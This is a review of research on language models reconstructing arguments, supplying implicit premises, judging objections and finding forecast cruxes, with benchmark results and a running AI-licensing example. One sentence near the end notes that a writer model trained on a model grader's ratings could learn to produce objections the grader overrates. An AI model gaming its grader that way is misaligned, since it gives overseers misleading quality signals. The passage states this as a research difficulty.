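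Larger models do better than GPT-4o-mini. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 argumentation tasks from 33 older datasets, including this one. With four solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached an F1 score of 0.91 on choosing the warrant, Qwen3-32B 0.88 and Mistral-22B 0.78. Without examples, they reached 0.87, 0.85 and 0.65. The same models scored at most 0.51 when naming which of 13 fallacies an argument contained, so having only two warrants to choose from probably explains part of their success on that task.

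Asking the models to think step by step lowered Llama's score to 0.55, close to chance, and Qwen's to 0.67. Qwen's lower score is weak evidence about its reasoning, because the model ran out of space before answering on 78% of the benchmark's argument-reasoning items, and Ajjour and colleagues gave each unfinished answer a random label.

### Writing the premise

A model that writes the premise itself gets no hints from candidate answers, but its answers are much harder to mark. In 2021, the main difficulty was still getting models to write good premises. Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan (2021), in *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models*, considered the warrant dataset too small to train a text generator, so they trained one on the related task of explaining what happened between two events in a story. Its premises were often not meaningful until they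 added a source of commonsense knowledge, which improved the premises in both automatic and human evaluation.

Current models write fluent premises without special training, and the difficulty now is scoring them. ArgBench includes four datasets for generating warrants and scores the results with BertScore, which measures how similar the model's text is to a reference answer. Every model, from one with seven billion parameters to GPT-4.1, averaged between 0.79 and 0.87 across all the benchmark's generation tasks. Since BertScore barely separates such different models, it is unlikely to distinguish good premises from bad ones. In one item of the warrant dataset, the right answer is that comment sections are "a welcome distraction from my work" and the wrong one is that they "always distract me from my work". The two support opposite claims, but their wording is so similar that the wrong answer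 would probably still score well. Ajjour and colleagues accept that reliable scoring would need human judges.

Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, returned to multiple choice because several different premises can fill the same gap. Their benchmark has 112,212 questions on essays, scientific papers, political debates and other texts. The model sees a whole argument and a diagram of part of it with one component blank, and picks the component that belongs there. The right answer is a sentence from the argument itself, so the task tests whether a model can follow the structure of an argument, but not whether it can supply something the author never wrote. A reviewer of plans needs to do both.

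### Checking a premise with a logic solver

Another way to grade a generated premise is to test whether the claim follows once the premise is added. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, built a pipeline that does this automatically. In their simplest example, the stated premise is "A tiger is walking in the cage" and the claim is "A tiger is moving".

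1. **Writing.** The language model DeepSeek v3.2 reads the premise and the claim and writes one to three short statements that lead from one to the other. The prompt tells it not to repeat the claim. (The tiger example skips this step. In a real run, these statements join the stated premise and go through all the steps below.)
2. **Parsing.** A second program turns each sentence into a diagram of who does what, and where. It drops tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural.
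3. **Translation.** The diagrams become logical formulas. The premise becomes arg0(walk, tiger) ∧ location(walk, cage), where "arg0" marks whoever performs the action and ∧ means "and". The claim becomes arg0(move, tiger).
4. **Matching.** To a logic program, "walk" and "move" are unrelated symbols. The pipeline therefore rewrites each part of a formula as a short phrase, such as "tiger walk" or "tiger move", and uses another model to measure how similar the phrases are. Here the similarity is 0.85. That is above the threshold of 0.6, so both phrases become the same symbol, x₁. The cage becomes x₂.
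5. **Solving.** A solver looks for a way to make the premise true and the claim false, which means satisfying x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₁, where ¬ means "not". No such way exists, so the claim follows.

Another model checks whether matched phrases conflict. If the claim were "The tiger is sleeping in the cage", that model would find that "sleep" conflicts with "walk", and the solver would report a contradiction.

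The tiger argument's missing premise is that whatever walks moves. The pipeline never lists this as a premise but introduces it in the fourth step as a similarity score, so anyone who wants to know what the argument assumes has to inspect the matches as well as the premises.

Feng and Hunter tested the pipeline on the warrant dataset and on ANLI, a collection of short stories with a missing explanation. In one story, Jane teaches piano and then spends the morning drinking coffee, and the explanation is that none of her students had a lesson. The table shows how often the solver confirmed that the claim followed, on 250 items where it should have.

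| Premises added | Stories | Warrant dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| One written by the model | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Two written by the model | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Three written by the model | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The second row shows that adding the premise people had marked as correct hardly helped, so the solver is bad at detecting whether a premise supports a claim. The model's premises did better, but that may be because their wording is closer to the claim. The formulas contain only "and" and "not", so in simple cases a claim follows when each of its parts resembles some part of the premises. A longer chain provides more parts to match. Feng and Hunter checked for false alarms using chains that the model had written to lead to a different conclusion, and longer helpful chains did not make the false alarms worse. But they tested only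 fixed pairs of candidates and left free generation of premises for later work.

Even a perfect solver could not determine whether a premise is useful. Feng and Hunter introduce argument completion with an example in which someone concludes from a forecast of rain that you should take an umbrella. The forecast (r) does not entail the conclusion (u), but adding r → u makes the argument valid. This is Burke's reiterative premise, "if P, then C", which repairs any argument and reveals nothing. In the pipeline, only the instruction not to repeat the claim discourages such answers.

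In another example, a damaged spider's web is the evidence for the claim that a large insect has recently escaped. The claim follows if we add the premise that torn webs result from prey escaping. The pipeline classes "wind tears a spiderweb" as neutral, which is logically correct. But the wind statement is more useful to a reviewer, because it points to the assumption that nothing other than an escaping insect tore the web.

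*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, August 2026) extended the method to argument graphs, which are diagrams of how the statements in a text support or attack each other. The solver had to classify 420 pairs of statements from a collection of 112 short texts by whether the first statement supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy was 0.43 with no added premises, 0.51 with one and 0.56 with a chain of four, while guessing would score 0.33.

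These scores overstate how well the method works, because the model receives each pair's label, support or contradiction, before it writes the premises, and the pipeline adds no premises to unrelated pairs. Even with that help, the solver was wrong on almost half of the pairs.

The longer chains are not obviously better at describing what an author assumed. In one pair, the claim is that landfills are a bad way to handle trash, and the reason is that they smell. When asked for one premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is probably what the author had in mind. When asked for six, it linked odour to poor decomposition, then to harmful gases, polluted air, damage to health, inadequate management and finally back to landfills. Each added step is another claim that could be false and that the author may never have believed.

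### Rebuilding the whole argument

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, work with whole arguments of up to a few paragraphs, which is closer to what a reviewer does. Their engine, GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction), has a model look for fallacies, then list the conclusion and the premises, both stated and unstated. The model translates the list into logic, and a solver checks that the conclusion follows and deletes any premise the proof doesn't use. After the list is translated back into English, a model judges whether it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If either check fails, the engine tries again.

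One example, from a debating handbook, is the argument that since we allow contraception we should also allow abortion, because both prevent the development of a potential human being. The engine first supplied the general principle that if we allow one practice that stops a potential human being from developing, we should allow any other that does the same. The judge rejected this as too broad, since it would also cover abstinence. The second attempt passed, with the key premise that if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in this respect, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion.

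The second version is more faithful to the handbook but less useful to a critic, because it comes close to saying that if the reasons hold, so does the conclusion. The objection about abstinence, which could lead someone to question the whole analogy, appeared only in the judge's feedback, not in the final list. Burke and Schwartz disagreed about the same choice between a narrow premise and a general one. GAAR favours the narrow premise, which is right for reporting what an author meant, but a person looking for weak points would also want to see the rejected drafts.

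All of GAAR's reconstructions are logically valid, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2 with its highest reasoning setting and a simple prompt. GAAR's perfect rate is partly by design, because it repeats the process until the reconstruction passes the solver's check. For arguments that aren't deductive, it just adds the reiterative premise.

Faithfulness is a better test, and Ryu and colleagues measured it by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose the more faithful of two reconstructions. An earlier engine won only 21% of its decided comparisons with GAAR, but GPT-5.2 won 49%. Sonnet 4.5, the model GAAR runs on, won 45% when simply prompted to reconstruct the argument, so GAAR's extra stages improved faithfulness only a little. A human expert who checked a sample agreed with Sonnet's choices 89% of the time. These comparisons show which of two reconstructions is better, but they don't measure what share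 of the real missing premises either one contains.

The team then used GAAR to build Arguinas, a training set of 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, a debate website, newspaper columns and language models. The arguments average 269 words and eight premises, and GAAR classed 41% of all premises as implicit. The share was 45% to 52% for the handbooks and the website but 38% for ordinary arguments written by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If that difference is real, tests on model-written text may make the task look easier than it is.

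### Twelve models and moral arguments

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, published in July 2026, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues tested twelve models on arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theory. They either gave the models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. In most conditions, the models also saw the relevant passage. A language model marked the answers against a reference list.

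F1 scores ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All twelve models did better at recovering premises than conclusions, by about 0.08 on average. The prompt asked for premises "based directly on the text", so the models were mostly restating what the text said, and their higher scores on premises are weak evidence that they can find hidden assumptions.

Kierans and colleagues then looked into why the scores were so low. They read the reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and found it attempting the task in good faith but losing marks for the form of its answers:

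- It listed too many answers. If a model offers four conclusions and one matches the single reference, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, and F1 is only 0.4.
- It split a reference in two. One reference conclusion says that deception and breaking promises are both wrong. Models often gave this as two separate statements, and the marking program matched neither.
- It stated a more general conclusion than the reference.

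In follow-up experiments with five newer models, telling a model how many premises to give improved scores the most. Claude Opus 4.5's score for recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most models. When Kierans and colleagues picked the best conditions for each model afterwards, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. That overstates the improvement, because the best results are likely to have benefited from chance. With one improved set of instructions for all five models, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

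A good part of the original shortfall therefore came from the test's format. Strategic documents still pose this problem, because nobody can tell a model how many hidden assumptions a plan has. A reviewer who asks for "all the assumptions" is giving the model the same kind of open-ended task as the original test, where models listed too much. Asking for exactly ten would shorten the list, but the reviewer would be guessing at the number.

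The follow-up also showed that some of the apparent skill came from memory. When the researchers gave models only the premises, without the passage, the models recovered the conclusion about as well as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. The arguments are famous and probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Models can't rely on that kind of memory when they analyze a new policy proposal.

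The numbers are rough. One model wrote all the reference arguments, one person built the reviewed set, and the marking program agreed only moderately with human marks (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). No humans took the test, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

### From short arguments to strategic documents

Based on these experiments, a current model can probably supply a sensible missing premise when given a reason and a claim and asked for the link between them. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, and newer ones should do better. But even with higher scores, the tests would still differ from reviewing a plan in three ways.

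One difference between these arguments and a strategic plan is length. The items in the warrant dataset are a sentence or two long, and even the arguments in Arguinas average less than a page. A forty-page strategy may contain hundreds of places where one sentence supports another. A model could write a premise for every one of them, but most would be safe to take for granted, and filling the gaps accurately would not help a planner decide which ones to worry about.

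The tests above also show the model that a premise is missing, and usually where. The model doesn't have to decide whether one is missing, which human annotators often can't agree on. In the licensing plan, a model that looked for the link between "the regulator will test each model" and "will catch dangerous models" would probably come up with "tests reveal danger". It might never find the assumptions that developers do not move abroad and that the harm comes after release, because neither links two sentences in the plan. To find the first, the reader has to imagine how companies would respond to the law.

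Finally, the missing premise in these tests is usually common knowledge. Habernal and colleagues deliberately selected for this, and it suits language models because they are trained on a great deal of text by people who share that knowledge. Some premises of a plan are also common knowledge, and a model may be better than a busy official at stating what everyone in the office takes for granted. But whether danger rises with training compute is a technical question on which experts could disagree, and a model that has learned the usual view may leave the assumption unstated because it is so widely accepted.

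Ryu and colleagues offer the best reply to these doubts. They found that practice in reconstructing arguments improves performance on other tasks. They trained small Qwen3 models on Arguinas, then trained them further on each of seven tasks, which included judging the quality of arguments, answering questions about civil procedure and solving logic problems from admission tests. For both model sizes, the Arguinas version ranked first on six of the seven tasks and second on the other. For example, the four-billion-parameter model scored 59 on the legal questions, compared with 47 when trained on that task alone, and 79 on the logic problems, compared with 74. Training on the same arguments without their reconstructions, or on loose commentary about them, did not help as consistently. This suggests that models learn something more general from taking arguments apart than how to fill a particular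 kind of gap.

Results were more mixed for instruction-tuned models that received no further training on the tasks. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 70 to 74 on choosing warrants but fell by two points on judging whether a conclusion was new. Qwen3-4B lost almost four points on the legal questions.

The seven tasks also resemble the training data more than they resemble a strategy. Most use short arguments, and one is the warrant dataset, where further training can again teach a model the telltale words. Ryu and colleagues found that including arguments with more than 290 words, or with nine or more premises, in the training set reduced the benefit. They attribute this to the test arguments being mostly short, with only about a tenth of them long. If so, training helps most on arguments similar to those in the training set, and preparing a model for strategic documents would require long reconstructions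 for training and long arguments for testing.

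## Raising and judging objections to an argument

Asking a language model for objections to a plan is another way to look for hidden assumptions. The licensing plan, for example, assumes that developers will not move abroad. That assumption doesn't fill a gap between two sentences, but a reader who attacks the plan will probably find it, because "they'll just train the model in another country" is one of the first objections people raise to a national licence.

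Someone then has to judge the objections, which means working out whether each one succeeds and how much of the argument fails if it does. Suppose a model writes 30 objections to the licensing plan, all stated with equal confidence. One is that small models can be dangerous. The rest are objections such as that the threshold may confuse the public, that regulators are slow, or that innovation matters too. An official who reads five at random has a one in six chance of seeing the objection about small models, and so will probably miss the important assumption even though the model found it. Asking for only five objections doesn't avoid the problem, because the model then has to judge which five to give.

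### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Philosophers can produce objections systematically by using argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning that make a conclusion plausible but leave it open to rebuttal. In the scheme for expert opinion, for example, an expert asserts a claim about their field, so the claim is probably true. Each scheme comes with critical questions to answer before accepting an argument, because they expose what the argument takes for granted. For expert opinion, they include whether the person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree.

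The licensing plan roughly follows the scheme for practical reasoning: we have a goal, this action would achieve it, so we should take the action. The usual critical questions for that scheme lead to most of the plan's hidden assumptions:

- Is the action possible? The regulator may be unable to detect training runs.
- Would it achieve the goal? The tests may not reveal danger, and models below the threshold may be dangerous too.
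- Does it have side effects that matter? Developers may move abroad.
- Is there a better way to achieve the goal? The government could license models by what they can do.

The same four questions apply to a plan for a bridge or a vaccination campaign. A reviewer can use them to decide where to look but still has to fill in the details, and a model that fills them in badly will produce little more than generic questions such as "Are there side effects?"

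### The 2025 shared task

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system in a 2025 shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same problem with the same data. The teams had to build systems that write critical questions.

The organisers supplied 189 excerpts from real political debates, averaging 138 words each, and listed the argumentation schemes in each. They also supplied reference questions for each excerpt and labelled each question useful, unhelpful or invalid. A useful question could challenge an argument in the text. An unhelpful question is valid but unlikely to challenge anything, and an invalid question can't be used against any argument in the text. For the licensing plan, "Can a model trained below the threshold be dangerous?" would be useful. "What exactly is a training run?" would probably be unhelpful,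 and "Why should the government ban AI research?" would be invalid because the plan doesn't propose a ban.

Each system had to write three questions for each of 34 new excerpts. A program compared every question with the reference questions and gave it the label of the most similar one. If none was similar enough, human evaluators decided whether the question was useful. The final score was the percentage of useful questions.

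The winning team divided the work between two models. One, the Questioner, wrote eight questions, four with the excerpt's argumentation schemes in the prompt and four without. The other, the Judge, picked the best three. In a test with six questions of each kind, 62% of the Judge's picks were useful, compared with 58% when the Questioner wrote all its questions without schemes and 57% when it wrote all of them with schemes.

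The team entered three versions of the system. One used two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), one used GPT-4o as the Judge, and one used GPT-4o in both roles. The program scored them 36.3, 44.1 and 50.0, respectively. After human evaluators marked the unmatched questions, the best entry reached 67.6, or 69 useful questions out of 102. Whichever version that was, the evaluators must have accepted at least three-fifths of its unmatched questions. The program's scores alone were far too low because the reference list was incomplete.

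Favero and colleagues also measured how much the Judge contributed by comparing three ways of choosing three questions from the small Questioner's eight on the 189 original excerpts. The oracle in the table uses the labels to pick useful questions whenever there are any.

| How the three questions were chosen | Useful | Unhelpful or invalid | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 55.9% | 18.4% | 25.7% |
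| By the Judge (Gemma 2 9B) | 59.3% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| By the oracle | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The Questioner nearly always wrote three useful questions, but the Judge did only 3.4 points better than chance at picking them out. It picked unhelpful and invalid questions about as often as random choice did. Its small gain came from picking questions that resembled those on the reference list.

The gap between the Judge and the oracle is partly due to the scoring, because the program gave no credit for unmatched questions and the oracle avoided them. If three-fifths of the unmatched questions were useful, as in the final test, random choice would score about 71%, the Judge 73% and the oracle 95%. The Judge would still miss most of the possible improvement over random choice.

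Among the randomly chosen questions, about 16% were unhelpful and 3% were invalid. Unhelpful questions are harder to filter out than invalid ones because a reviewer can't reject them for being wrong and has to notice that the answer would change nothing.

The prompt also told the Judge to treat several similar questions as a sign of importance and to pick the best of them. This improved the scores, but copying it is risky when reviewing plans. Several questions may raise the same point only because it is obvious, and the most valuable hidden assumption may come up in just one question.

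Both small models were weak even by 2025 standards, and a current model would probably judge objections better. Testing this requires a set of objections that experts have rated for quality.

### Rating objections one at a time

The largest collection of such ratings for conceptual arguments is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. By August 2026, it contained 560 position texts and 1,461 objections. The position texts range from a single sentence to an essay of many pages. In the 2025 version, most came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, and the rest from sources such as philosophy coursework and language models. Language models also wrote about half of the objections in that version.

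The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Cooper and colleagues wanted questions that nobody can settle by looking up the answer or applying an agreed method, but that arguments can still help answer. Many strategic questions fit this description, such as how AI will change the balance of power between countries. The researchers argue that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. For example, supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to a version of the theory that covers only finite cases.

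Experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 on several scales. Four of them matter most here:

- **Centrality** is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the objection refutes those claims.
- **Correctness** is the share of the objection that is true, whether or not it matters to the position.
- **Clarity** is how precisely a careful reader can work out what the objection means.

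There are also ratings for irrelevant material ("dead weight"), for whether the objection keeps to a single issue, and for overall quality.

Centrality is a graded version of the negation test, in which the rater judges how much of the argument survives without a claim. In the rubric's example, someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would be enough to establish Z. The chance of Z is then 75%. If X is false, it falls to 50%, which is a third lower, so an objection to X has a centrality of about 1/3.

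Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the objection refutes. The product is more reliable than either number because raters who agree on how much an objection refutes often split that amount differently between centrality and strength. For example, one position in the dataset defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. One objection is that it still forces voters to think strategically. One rater gave this objection a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

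The rubric gives low marks to several objections common in model-written reviews. "The position does not justify its claims" should usually get a strength of zero because it identifies no specific flaw. So should the remark that a policy could have other, unnamed downsides, because anyone who proposes a policy already knows that. A complaint that the author ignores an issue's "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the reviewer says which ones.

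Adding a bad argument to a good one usually doesn't reduce the product of strength and centrality. An objection that is 90% wrong but includes one decisive point refutes the position as thoroughly as that point would alone. The errors lower its correctness score instead, so a perfect refutation surrounded by errors and waffle may get only 0.5 overall. The rubric therefore scores finding the important point separately from presenting it clearly.

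An objection can expose a hidden assumption that the argument depends on and still get a low overall rating on these scales. "The plan assumes X, but X may be false" has the same centrality as "the plan assumes X, and X is false". But unless X is obviously doubtful, an objection that only points out that the author hasn't justified X gets a low strength score under the rubric. That makes sense when the aim is to refute a position, but a planner would often be glad to learn of the assumption and could then investigate whether it is true.

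### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in LMCA tries to refute the common philosophical view that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. It uses characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. According to the position, both premises are also factual, since the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether that person's beliefs are true. If so, a moral conclusion follows from facts alone.

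The weak objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The word appears only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who rejects all of morality could accept the premise after asking her what she believes.

The strong objection attacks the second premise. Aunt Dahlia has moral beliefs, so if all her beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The premise looks like a report on her reliability, but it implies this large moral claim, and if the claim is false, so is the premise. Plumer's version of the negation test would exclude this assumption because a single stated premise already implies it, even though it is the assumption the position's author overlooked.

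Three experts rated both objections. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the weak one as follows:

| Scale | Weak objection: experts | Weak objection: Claude Opus 4 | Strong objection: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

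The model and the experts both rated the objection as clear and directed at the core of the position, but they differed on whether it succeeded. The model's explanation included the fact that the first premise is grammatically a description of a belief, which is why the objection fails. The explanation still described the premise as one that "smuggles in normative content" and labeled this a well-known fallacy.

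Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes, but a typical kind, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. Showing models some rated examples first prevented some of these failures. A person who trusted Opus 4's rating would have tried to fix the first premise, which has nothing wrong with it, and might never have looked at the second.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

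Models have become better judges since then. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined LMCA with two other tests. The team is mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The index has three parts:

- **LMCA (60%)** tests how closely a model's ratings of objections match the experts' ratings.
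- **ACCoRD (20%)** tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than it gives A alone when asked about each separately. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the researchers checked by hand.
- **DTBench (20%)** has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that they concern situations in which an agent's decisions are informative about what similar agents, such as its own copies, will do.

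Random guessing scores 0. A perfect model would score about 100 on ACCoRD and DTBench, but only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain noise that no model could predict. The highest possible score on the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate in about a year. DTBench is already close to its ceiling, with Claude Fable 5 correctly answering 98% of its questions, so further increases in the index must come from the other two parts. If the trend has continued, models released since August score higher than Opus 5.

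According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so the score doesn't show whether a model's ratings are consistently too high or too low. A model that rated every objection 0.3 higher than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation. It could sort a list of objections, but it would give too many warnings to someone who asked whether a plan had any serious problems.

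The 2025 draft used a different measure, based on whether the model and the expert rank two objections to the same position in the same order. If they don't, the model's error is the difference between the expert's two ratings. By the main rater's scores, ranking the weak Aunt Dahlia objection above the strong one would be an error of a full point, while swapping two objections rated 0.45 and 0.43 would be an error of only 0.02. The average error was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. Turning on a model's extended "thinking" made little difference.

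### One researcher's ratings

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 objections have a second rating, and more than half have only one. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts Cooper's ratings.

Cooper's ratings sometimes differ sharply from those of other raters. One position in the dataset is that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only active interference by other people can. The objection is that a person born without legs and a person whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree to walk. Cooper gave this objection 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If Cooper's rating were the only one, a model that agreed with the majority would lose marks on objections like this.

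Cooper and colleagues tested how often this happens. Four raters independently rated 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions to change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. Three large disagreements remained. On a scale that combines the separate ratings, each rater's first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13, while GPT-5's differed by 0.17.

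Cooper also rechecked most of these objections before seeing anyone else's ratings. This recheck alone reduced Cooper's average distance from the group's final view from 0.123 to 0.077. Much of the original difference apparently came from oversights, which more time can fix, rather than from an unusual philosophical outlook. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an announcement of an earlier version, reports that a single rating takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour.

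This is a good reply to the charge that the ratings are arbitrary, but a weaker one to the charge that they are narrow. Four of the six raters are dataset authors, and the final average includes the ratings of everyone who took part in the discussion. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results. A panel of civil servants or engineers might well disagree with philosophers about how much detail an objection needs to count as a refutation.

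### Style as a clue to quality

A model could also score well on LMCA without following the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written objections in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a distinctive style. The raters didn't see who had written an objection but could often guess. A model that learned to recognise the researchers' prose would match many of the ratings.

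*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how researchers trained the language model Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the experts' ratings. They asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, without written reasoning, and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Training moved those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. Otherwise, the model could have learned to predict a middling rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest.

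Training improved the model's performance on the test objections in all five runs, each of which divided the data into training and test sets differently. It closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much better judge. In one run, which used only 343 objections for training, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076. Training for four times as long reduced the error to 0.053, even with fewer objections.

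Most of the improvement was on bad objections. In one test set, the experts had rated 58 model-written objections at 0.1 or below. The untrained model rated these 0.72 on average and rated 29% of them at least 0.9, compared with 10% of equally bad objections written by people. After training, it rated none of the objections in either group that high.

If a model writes 40 objections to a plan and 36 are worthless, a user who keeps only those the untrained model rates 0.9 or higher would still have about ten worthless ones (29% of 36). This estimate is probably somewhat pessimistic, because model judges helped choose which model-written objections went into LMCA, so the dataset contains a disproportionate share of bad objections that sound plausible.

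The researchers tested the model on paraphrases of the objections and on Mandarin translations to check whether it had merely learned to recognise a style. It still did better than the untrained model on the paraphrases, but it did worse on the translations in two of the five divisions. Longer training greatly improved the Mandarin results in the one division where the researchers tried it.

The model therefore didn't just memorise the wording. The researchers acknowledge that it may still rely on features that survive translation. Length is an obvious candidate, because long objections stay long when translated. A harder test would include objections by the same experts that are long and careful but fail for a subtle reason. The Aunt Dahlia pair comes close, since both objections begin with the same sentence, but the strong one is longer.

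Paraphrasing also doesn't reduce the dependence on one rater. The model learned mainly from Cooper's ratings and was tested mainly against Cooper's ratings of other objections. If Cooper systematically prefers, for instance, objections that attack a definition, the trained model would score better by sharing that preference.

### Writing objections

The Conceptual Reasoning Index scores how well models judge objections, not how well they write them. A model with a high score might recognise "developers will move abroad" as a serious objection to the licensing plan but never come up with it. The shared task did test writing, but on short debate excerpts and with models that are now old.

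Cooper and colleagues hope to add objection writing to the index and have a method for scoring it. One model writes a new objection to a position in LMCA. A second model reads the rubric and the existing objections with their expert ratings, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate. As with other uses of models as graders, the writer and the grader may share the same mistakes. The problem would be worse if developers used the grader's ratings to train the writer, since the writer could learn to produce objections that the grader overrates. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this as a likely major difficulty.

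LMCA's judging task also requires less fact-checking than reviewing a plan often does. Raters have to verify factual claims only when that is easy, and can otherwise give their best guess. This is sensible for philosophy, where the facts are rarely in dispute, and only a small minority of the objections in the early version concerned AI safety or decision theory. Objections to a strategy, however, often depend on facts. A model can rate the centrality of "small models can be dangerous" from the licensing plan alone, but it needs outside evidence about what small models can do to rate the objection's strength.

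## Finding the assumptions that decide a forecast or scenario

A "crux" is a disputed sub-question whose answer could change the conclusion. The term comes from "double crux", a technique for resolving disagreements that Duncan Sabien described in 2017.

Suppose two advisers disagree about the licensing plan. One supports it because she expects the regulator's tests to reveal danger, and the other opposes it because he expects them to miss it. Good evidence about the tests would probably change one adviser's mind, so the quality of the tests is a crux. Both advisers also take it for granted that danger rises with compute. That assumption is load-bearing, because if it's false the plan fails however good the tests are. But it isn't a crux, because the advisers will never argue about it.

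Looking for disagreements is a good way to find some of the assumptions that decide a forecast or scenario, but it tends to miss the ones everyone shares. This matters for language models because the easiest disagreements to collect are between a model's own answers, which may all share the same assumptions.

### Cruxes among a model's own forecasts

A model that forecasts the same event ten times may give ten different probabilities, for different reasons. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) look for a model's cruxes in the disagreements between these runs. One of their examples is whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. If every run includes the assumption that Frontier has enough cash, then cash doesn't count as a crux, even if the whole forecast depends on it.

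They compared three ways of finding these cruxes:

- **In advance.** A model predicts what the rollouts will disagree about, without seeing any of them.
- **From one rollout.** A model reads one finished forecast and lists the factual premises on which it depends.
- **From many rollouts.** A model reads finished forecasts two at a time and lists the factual questions on which each pair takes different sides.

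The third way costs the most, and Reber and colleagues used its results as the standard for judging the other two.

The forecasts covered 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. The Metaculus events ranged from geopolitics to technology. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, forecast each one about 30 times, searching the web afresh each time. For the basketball games, the researchers kept the evidence fixed. The forecasting system wrote three scouting reports on each team before the tournament, and each rollout used one report per team, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 rollouts per game. GPT-5.4 nano wrote these rollouts and also did the predicting and comparing.

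### Matching cruxes and shuffling labels

Two lists can express the same crux in different words. To match such cruxes, the researchers used a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts correspond. Two cruxes counted as equivalent if settling one would settle the other. A clustering program then grouped the equivalent cruxes. The 50 cruxes, 25 from each list, formed about 20 clusters per basketball game but only about five per Metaculus event. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists.

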